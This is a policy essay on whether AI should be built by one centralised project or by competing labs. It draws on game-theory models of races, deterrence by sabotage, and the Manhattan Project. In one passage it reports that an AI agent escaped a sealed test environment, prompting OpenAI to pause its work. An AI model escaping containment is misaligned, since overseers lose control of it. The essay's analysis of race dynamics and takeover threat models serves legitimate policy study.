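# A centralised AI project or a race: the dilemma and the constraints behind it

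## The choice and the two assumptions behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, are trying to build one or both. Many people who fear the result, including some who run those companies, disagree about who should build it. Some want a single project with safety as its first priority. Others think such a project would hold more power than anyone could check, and would rather have several developers compete, even though competition makes them rush. Both sides raise good objections, so the choice can look like a dilemma.

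In October 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described to his staff three ways the AI race could end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the remarks on October 19, and other outlets relayed the details. *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, attributes the account to two people who knew what Altman had said at the meeting. The account is therefore second-hand, and OpenAI has not published it as strategy.

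One possible outcome is an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects countries' nuclear facilities. Companies would keep developing AI, but would have to let inspectors in once their systems passed some level of capability. Altman called for something like this in a May 2023 post with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The agency they proposed would inspect systems, require audits, and track energy use and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

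Altman called another ending the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. About ten years ago, Hassabis proposed an international AI institute resembling CERN, the European physics laboratory. In Altman's version, the largest labs merge or channel their research through one body, and that body supplies new models to the countries that cooperate with it. Hassabis now asks for much less. In July 2026, according to 虎嗅网, he proposed a standards body to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

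The remaining ending is the "Eliezer plan", in which one company reaches recursive self-improvement (AI that keeps improving itself), grows enormously rich from it, and uses the money to cut every other developer off from compute. In Altman's words, it "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which most AI runs. The plan is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years that advanced AI threatens human survival. The name is a little unfair to him. 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), another Chinese account, notes that his 2022 essay used burning all GPUs as a measure of how drastic an act it would take to stop others from building a deadly AI, and that he wrote that he did not advocate it.

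Altman appeared to favour the regulator. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes him as saying of the monopoly, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He also told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for. But a regulator and a merger both need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and Altman said that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors such as Anthropic in the meantime. 虎嗅网 adds its own explanation, arguing that if a model comes late, users and software developers move to another company, and investors judge the company accordingly. By this reasoning, a company that wants to build superintelligence safely later has to compete for it now.

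OpenAI's own record fits this only in part. In its 2018 charter, as 新智元 recounts, the company promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. In April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts before going further. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sealed test environment. The company called the pause "a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. So OpenAI can lose some ground and survive, and the defensible version of Altman's claim is probably that it cannot do so for long, or alone.

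### The argument in numbered form

Altman's remarks contain most of a more general argument. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Racing is dangerous. Developers who go faster, or with less care, than they would without a rival leave too little time to make AI safe.
2. A single project is costly. It gives a small group power that others cannot check, and it may provoke the rivals it leaves out.
3. Development needs profit. Only companies that sell AI can raise the money for it, and a company that slows down loses the money.
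4. Rivals race regardless. Whatever one developer or country does, the others, above all China, carry on at full speed.
5. So every option is bad. Careful development by several parties at once is out of reach, and what remains is a dangerous race or a costly project.

Nothing here depends on the exact definition of AGI. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman accepted a working definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work, but warned that arguments over whether a system qualifies can hide how capable it has become.

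Two of the argument's four premises are judgements about how bad an outcome would be: that racing is dangerous and that a single project has serious drawbacks. Alone, they count against two options without showing how many others exist. The dilemma rests on the other two premises, that development needs profit and that rivals will race regardless, because these leave so few options. Even if all four premises hold, the argument doesn't show which of the bad options is worse.

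If racing is safe enough, the conclusion is to let developers compete. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta come closest to this view. Their main fear is a small group of gatekeepers, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), which surveys company leaders' rival plans. There is also a reasonable argument that competition somewhat improves safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on centralising Western development, mentions that rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety work to look responsible. This weakens the assumption that racing is too dangerous but doesn't remove it, because the same note counts racing as a reason why projects might fail to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause would be most valuable.

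If instead a single project had only small downsides, because outsiders could check its power and would tolerate it, the argument would favour building one. Forethought is sceptical about the checks, because a project can abandon rules it adopts as policy more easily than it can escape the discipline of competition.

Suppose next that development does not need profit, because public money or patient owners could pay for it. A company could then slow down without going out of business, which would remove much of the pressure to race within a country. The dilemma would remain between states, because governments could still race each other. Removing the need for profit would therefore solve less of the problem than people who blame the profit motive may hope.

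Dropping the assumption that rivals will race regardless has larger consequences. If the others slow down when one does, mutual restraint becomes an option again, and the conclusion fails even if profit still drives development. A company that lives by selling AI loses no customers to its competitors under a speed limit that binds them all. Investors might put in less money under such a limit, but that would slow development further, which is what people afraid of a race wanted. A government can impose a limit on all the companies in its territory but not on a foreign country, so the argument depends more on the claim about rivals, in its international form, than on the claim about profit. Altman himself seems to doubt that rivals will race regardless, since he told Fortune that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete.

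A participant in a race may also have caused its rival's haste. In 2017 people at OpenAI discussed setting countries against one another to raise money for the company. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which draws on a feature in The New Yorker, quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, who called the idea a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. The plan, in Clark's words, "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped it after some employees threatened to quit. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that the company disputes that anyone took the idea seriously, while former employees maintain that it was real. On either account, a government that joined such a race would have been responding to a situation someone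 had designed.

### Five things that "one project" can mean

People who argue about centralisation often mean different projects. At least five are worth distinguishing, and the main difference between them is which race each would end.

| Form | Who controls it | Race it ends | Race it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| State project | One government, directly or through a contractor | Between that country's companies | With other countries |
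| Merger of companies | The owners and directors of the merged company | Between the companies that join | With companies and countries outside |
| Alliance project | Several friendly governments | Between the allies and their companies | With countries outside the alliance |
| World project | All the leading AI countries together | All open racing | With anyone who leaves or builds in secret |
| One company's monopoly | The winner | All of it, while the advantage lasts | None, until someone catches up |

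These types of project overlap in practice. Altman's merger would supply models to cooperating countries, which makes it more like an alliance or world project, and his 2023 post with Brockman and Sutskever raised the idea of a project led by major governments that would absorb many existing efforts. Forethought's single Western project is an alliance project in name, but Forethought expects it to work so closely with the US government that it might behave like a state project.

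新智元 remarks that the merger and the monopoly both leave only one organisation able to build the strongest AI, and that they differ only in whether the companies signed an agreement or lost to a competitor. That difference seems more important than the remark allows. Companies negotiating a merger can demand terms beforehand, such as who may inspect the project and who may stop it, while a company that has already beaten its competitors has no need to offer any.

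An argument for one form of centralised project may not hold for another. The claim that centralising would end the race is roughly true of a world project but false of a merger between three American companies, which would leave China's developers unaffected. Any project with outside rivals also has to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Forethought's researchers think a single project would be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target, and they don't claim to know which effect is larger.

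The regulator that Altman prefers is missing from the table because it does not centralise development. Several companies would continue building AI, and only the authority to inspect and stop them would be centralised. This is the careful development by several parties that is supposed to be unattainable under the numbered argument. Altman therefore favours a way out of the dilemma while running his company on the premise that none exists. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since a person can want a rule for everyone and decline to follow it alone. But much then depends on what he means by "cannot" when he says that OpenAI cannot lose ground.

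### Fixed, conditional and chosen constraints

A fixed constraint is one that nobody involved can change in time. For example, a driver who must cross a river tonight where there is no bridge faces a fixed constraint, even though engineers could build a bridge there in three years.

A conditional constraint holds only while others act as they do. For example, two shopkeepers on the same street both open on Sundays, though each would rather stay at home, because whichever closed alone would lose customers to the other. If both closed, neither would lose any. A chosen constraint is one that the party citing it could drop, as when a restaurant says it cannot seat a guest without a jacket because of its own dress code.

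"We can't slow down" might describe a fixed, conditional or chosen constraint, and each needs a different remedy. People can plan around a fixed constraint, but a conditional one requires several people to change their behaviour at once, and a chosen one requires asking the party to reconsider. The label also depends on who is speaking. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, and list the obstacles to a coordinated effort: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Donald Trump. Trump's opposition is conditional for the companies, because it lasts as long as he keeps it up, but chosen for Trump himself. Plans to sell shares to the public also look chosen, at least in their timing, since OpenAI said that September that it would not go public in 2026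 while its safety work continued.

Competition between the companies looks conditional, and their leaders talk as if they think so too. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours, even if it reduced growth. Five weeks later, news broke that Altman had told his staff OpenAI could not give ground. The endorsements and Altman's statement are consistent if each company would slow down provided that the others did, which is the shopkeepers' position. They are also consistent with a less flattering reading, in which endorsing a slowdown required no sacrifice and the companies would find some new reason to keep going.

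Statements alone are not enough to tell which of those readings is right. On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed limits on capability that all labs would share, arguing that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Labs cannot easily see for themselves whether a rival is keeping to a limit.

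## What game models say about racing and merging

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, so it applies to standoffs like the one between the AI companies. Its models can show what a competitor would have to believe for racing to be its best choice, and how much would change if some of the competitors merged, but they can't predict what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do.

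A game model consists of players, the choices open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player likes each outcome. Theorists usually solve it by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own choice, even if the outcome is terrible for all of them.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its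 AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams may know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. The case in which everything is public is the easiest to work through. Say the strongest team is ahead of the runner-up by d and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up must make up the gap by dropping precautions, so it can win only with a safety level just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the runner-up. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Undercutting the leader pays when

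s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can have without losing, which is d/e, or 1 if its lead is large enough for complete safety. This gives s = min(1, d/e), the same result as Armstrong and colleagues. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with enmity 0.5 can choose a safety level of at most 0.4. If the rival's enmity is 1, the maximum falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

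The following figures apply that formula to cases the paper doesn't work out. Capabilities run from 0 to 1. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is 1/(n + 1), so with full enmity the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1). The formula doesn't cover a team without rivals, but such a team chooses complete safety because no one can beat it by taking less care.

| Competing teams | Average risk, e = 1 | Average risk, e = 0.5 |
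|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

These percentages depend on the assumed range of capabilities, so they aren't forecasts. If capabilities ran from 0 to 2 instead, the 75% would drop to 53%. The differences between the rows are more informative. In the model, going from two teams to one removes all the risk, but going from three to two removes very little, so a merger of two American companies would make little difference if a Chinese competitor carried on.

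The risk after a merger depends on how much stronger the merged team is than either of its parts. If it simply keeps the better of the two capabilities, the average risk is still 67%. One time in three, the merging teams are the two front-runners, and the merger doubles the average lead. Otherwise the foreign team is first or second, and the gap between first and second stays the same. If the merged team could add its two capabilities together, the average risk would fall to about 46%. Pooling compute might combine capabilities a little like this, though pooling management probably wouldn't.

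In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between three teams reduces the risk of disaster more than merging two of them. They suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and they also recommend encouraging teams to merge. But their model assumes equal enmity between every pair of teams. If American companies mind losing to each other less than they mind losing to China, a domestic merger would remove only the weaker rivalry.

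The model's oddest result is that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that can't tell how close its rival is has less reason to cut its precautions. When no team knows anyone's capability, the average risk with full enmity is 50% for two teams and 67% for three. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than haste. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

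A newer model supports part of the case for merging. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which companies divide between speed and safety. When more companies share the pool, a larger part of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Consolidation and a cautious public competitor each improve the outcome under some of the conditions the model covers.

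### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In the Armstrong model, no team can decline to build AI. Simpler games, in which two sides each choose restraint or racing, show whether restraint could last. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other side holds back | Other side races |
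|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced. Promises don't help, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

| Trust dilemma | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
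| Hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a trust dilemma, each side does best by matching the other's choice. Suppose holding back is worth 4 if the other side also holds back and 0 if it races, while racing is worth 3 if the other side holds back and 1 if it races. If the other side holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better when p is above 50%. The two shopkeepers who open on Sundays are in a trust dilemma if each would stay at home when the other did. If either would rather open and take the other's customers, they are closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

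In both tables, a side does worst when it holds back alone, so fear of that result can't show which game the players are in. Yet people who call AI a prisoner's dilemma usually cite that fear, saying that if we stop, China won't. The two games differ in whether a side would still race if it knew that its rival had stopped.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for when racing alone is worse than nobody building the AI. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the harm done by an AI that doesn't, and q the chance that control fails. A side that races alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, compared with zero if nobody builds. Racing alone is therefore worse when q is greater than W/(W + D), however bad it would be to lose the race. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and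 if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Some company heads talk as if they are in a trust dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

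Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out a similar threshold for governments in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose whether to keep to a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI or war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. Accelerating while the rival keeps to the baseline therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff but also brings the loss c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

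For example, suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and the cautious country has a 30% chance of winning. The gain from racing is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, and both countries will race unless they put the shared danger above 16. If the winner shares enough for the loser to get 60, the gain falls to 8. This favours projects that promise their results to outsiders, as Altman's version of the Hassabis plan does, if the outsiders believe the promise.

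Other recent models reach a prisoner's dilemma more directly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That measure leaves out disaster, so a pause can only lower it, and the conclusion is more or less built in. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* does include a catastrophe and still finds a "suicide region" in which both players race however large the catastrophe is. If a disaster would hit both sides whoever caused it, and a player is sure its rival will race anyway, the disaster gives that player no reason to hold back. The result depends on that certainty and on leaders who see coming second as a practically infinite loss.

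The gap between the rivals also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe for racing. When the two are nearly level, the temptation to cut corners is strongest and racing dominates. When one is well ahead, it may pause because it would probably win anyway, while the country behind races for a chance to overtake. In this model, a merger that gave American developers a long lead could make them more careful and China less so. As the harm feared from losing control rises, both countries come to prefer a mutual pause, and eventually each would pause whatever the other did.

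Roussel and colleagues think the public's estimate of this cost is already rising. They cite open letters and polls, including a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. American polls are weak evidence of what any government would give up, and no evidence of what China's would.

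### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the trust dilemma through a different argument. They accept the premises of people who want the United States to race, and argue that these premises imply that racing is self-defeating. One premise is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, so large that rivals could no longer resist, even with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

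If both are true, a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack its rival's project before it is finished. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could also keep the project secret, but data centres, electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers are hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to have time for safety. Spying by the rivals doesn't help either, because it lets them keep up if it works and gives them more reason to attack if it fails.

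The premises also imply that the AI will be harder to control. An advantage that large requires very fast progress, since rivals could catch up with or stop a project that improved gradually. Fast progress leaves less time to work out how to control the result. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that if a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is in use for half as long before the next replaces it, so researchers have its help with safety for half as long. They then reach every level of capability knowing less about safety than they would have without the race. This is a good answer to the hope that AI will do the safety research by itself in time, at least if AI systems are doing much of that research.

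Finally, whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, army and voters. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short version of the paper, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with such a system. That question would be just as hard to answer for a single national project with no foreign rivals left.

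Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer mutual restraint and need only moderate confidence in each other to choose it. The example in their paper seems to contain an error. As printed, a side that holds back alone gets 2 and the side that races gets 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side does and leave no dilemma. If those two numbers are swapped, restraint is the better choice when the other side has at least a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) of holding back. This threshold falls as a mutual race becomes worse relative to mutual restraint, so an agreement could hold even if checks on compliance missed a fair number of violations.

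Katzke and Futerman write as if any non-negligible chance of war, lost control or political upheaval were enough to make both governments prefer restraint. This is the weak point in their argument, because by the formula in the LessWrong post, such a chance is enough only if the harm is large compared with the prize. Their own illustration also shows how easily distrust can lead a government to race. In it, a US government thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the US holds back. It regards China building it as just as ruinous as losing control, so it builds, because a 10% chance of ruin is better than a 20% chance. The argument also won't persuade someone who rejects its premises and expects AI to spread gradually and make many countries richer, though that person has less reason to race in the first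 place.

A different objection is that decisions are made by leaders, whose payoffs can differ from those of their citizens. A leader who wins the race might gain enormous wealth, power or a place in history, while citizens would bear most of the risk. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* noted that getting superintelligence quickly might determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The post's author replied that most government leaders aren't thinking about life extension, though company heads may well be.

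Leaders and citizens can face different dilemmas if they weigh disaster differently. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%. For citizens who think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, so they are in a trust dilemma and would stop if the other country did. For a leader who thinks the two are equally large, the threshold is 50%, so the same 20% risk puts the leader in a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty that is in both countries' interests might then fail because it isn't in the interests of the leaders who would sign it.

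### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman count an attack on the leading project among the dangers of racing, but AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think the threat of one could keep the peace. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into lasting dominance. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

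In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics. They think the right stabilising measures could turn the urge to sabotage into a system of deterrence, which the original paper called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The Center for AI Safety likens it to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still retaliate.

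The payoff tables show why this could work. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If sabotage would stop a lone racer with probability r and leave it with nothing, racing alone is worth 4(1 − r), which is less than 3 when r is above 25%. A fairly modest threat of sabotage could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even if the two sides were no friendlier to each other.

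The threat of sabotage mostly weakens the case for a centralised project. A national project that aims at dominance is the kind a rival would threaten to sabotage, and Katzke and Futerman point out that gathering development in one place for security makes it easier to destroy in one attack. Supporters often want such a project to pull far ahead and then use its lead to work on safety, but it would never get that lead if the threat of sabotage worked.

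Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe. A missile launch is easy to detect, but a government that relies on sabotage has to recognise that a rival is close to superintelligence before the rival gets there. It can count data centres in satellite pictures, but it can't see a better algorithm that way. It could attack a harmless project and perhaps start a war, or wait until it is too late to deter the rival. The forecaster Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence because a country can rebuild a wrecked data centre, and would probably hide the next one better. These objections seem strong against sabotage as a lasting system, but they are weaker against the narrower claim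 that a bid for monopoly would tempt rivals to try it.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once. Real companies can change course every month and respond to what they see their rivals doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without any government making them.

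In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete stop to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

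If the danger is small, the companies race. If it is great enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, racing and "pacing" are both equilibria. In pacing, the leader waits for its rival and for safety to catch up, and the two then advance together no faster than safety does.

One of their examples falls in this middle range. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival never stops racing, gets a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. With the same settings, two evenly matched companies get 0.400 each under their formulas if they pace forever and 0.345 if they race forever. So a leader that slows down risks a small loss and stands to gain much more if its rival does the same, but two companies that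 expect each other to race will still race.

In these models, companies that want only profit can still hold back, because a disaster would end their profits. This counts against the premise that the need for profit rules out careful development. The premise still holds in a weaker form. Less patient companies have less reason to hold back, so a company whose investors want their money soon is more likely to race.

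Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company can work on an internal model for months before releasing it, and the longer it can do so unseen, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. In the middle range, with a further limit on how high the risk can climb, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, knowledge about rivals is dangerous, because teams choose only once and can use it only to decide how many precautions to drop. Companies that keep choosing can use it to respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide for companies that release new AI models several times a year.

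Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, bears more directly on merging. In its model, a company that stops developing AI can't restart, and only further development adds danger. A company with no rival would still develop AI for a while, until the extra profit no longer justified the risk. Two competitors always go at least that far. If they see each other's decisions immediately and each knows that the other is rational, they also stop by a definite point, which isn't much further in several of the cases the paper works out. Merging the two companies would therefore gain little in those cases.

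When trust is low and each company thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in certain disaster. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only even faster detection restores it.

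Restraint may also become harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Abraham and colleagues found that a cautious pace is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the income that countries earn from ordinary AI in the meantime matters more.

### What the payoffs leave out

The first row of the Armstrong table, in which a single team runs no risk, is the strongest support for a centralised project in any of these models. This result assumes that teams skimp on safety only to beat rivals. The lone company in *Racing to Ruin* has no competition and still accepts some danger for profit. A government project might do the same for prestige, to meet a deadline, or through incompetence. The payoffs in the Armstrong model also leave out what the public would lose if one group held unchecked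 power. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, whatever the team does with it afterwards.

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine which of the two games applies. With the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use, the LessWrong formula makes racing alone a bad bet if disaster is at least six times as bad as winning is good. With a 1% risk, disaster would have to be more than 99 times as bad. People who have thought about AI for years disagree about the chance of disaster by more than the difference between 1% and 15%, and the mathematics can't resolve that disagreement.

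Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies a great deal. It assumes that AGI will arrive, and gives no advantage to a country that lets its rival go first and learns from the rival's mistakes. It also ignores the possibility that a hasty country has small accidents and is slowed by a public backlash. Perhaps most importantly, it assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. Suppose that both think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 2%. The more worried government would hold back if the other did. The less worried one would race even if its rival had stopped, so reassuring each government about the other's intentions would not help. Someone would first have to convince the less worried government that the danger is greater, or penalise it more for racing.

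## What earlier state and international projects show

In the Armstrong model, a team without rivals takes every precaution. Governments have sometimes run large technical projects with no close rival, or with a rival they had misjudged, and these projects offer some evidence of how such teams behave in practice. Advocates of a centralised AI project usually cite CERN, the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs) or Intelsat (a consortium that built a worldwide satellite telephone network). The sample is small, and they tend to pick the precedent that suits them.

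### The Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of this. The US Army took over the American work in the summer of 1942, and three years later it had two working types of bomb.

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion. Most of this paid for the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made uranium and plutonium, and only a small part went to designing the bombs. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts spending in the peak year at about 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Apollo programme at its peak. That share of US GDP was roughly $80 billion in 2020 and would now be more than $120 billion.

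Very few people could check the Manhattan Project. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Neither did most of the members of Congress who voted to fund it. When Senator Harry Truman's committee began asking about the plants, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. Truman got a full account only in April 1945, after he had become president. Even then he didn't control each use of the bomb. The order of July 1945 let the air force drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, and Truman reserved the decision for himself only on August 10, after the bombing of Nagasaki.

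The Manhattan Project's secrets were kept better from Congress than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy. But the Soviet Union still had to build its own plants to produce the plutonium, which took four years. An AI project would have less of this protection, because a thief who copied the model weights would need only enough computers to run them.

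The race with Germany that justified the American bomb project was over before the US Army joined it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Germany decided in June 1942 not to rush to build a bomb. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists working on the German programme expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the German army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans didn't know this. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

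One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, then left on grounds of conscience. The others carried on through Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the first test in July, for several reasons. Japan was still fighting, and a bomb might make an invasion unnecessary. Some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and Groves, the general in charge, expected Congress to ask what its $2 billion had bought. Rotblat later wrote that the reason his colleagues gave most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but it never reached him.

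The Bulletin article concludes that the sprint to build the bomb did nothing to deter Hitler and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. That is a little harsh on the people who started it, because a German bomb was a reasonable fear in 1939 and even in 1942, and the consequences of wrongly dismissing it would have been enormous. The worse failure was that nobody had settled in advance what evidence would end the project, and by the time the evidence arrived, the people running it had found other reasons to continue. The episode also bears on the premise that rivals will race regardless. For more than two years after Germany had stopped racing, almost everyone in the project believed it still was, because secrecy on both sides kept them from finding out.

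American officials have nevertheless taken the project as a model for AI. A congressional commission recommended a similar programme in 2024, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She thinks the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much can depend on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make an equally personal decision to release a model. But a nuclear launch kills people directly, within half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, when someone uses it to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, for example. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with such threats,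 both of which a crash programme would reduce.

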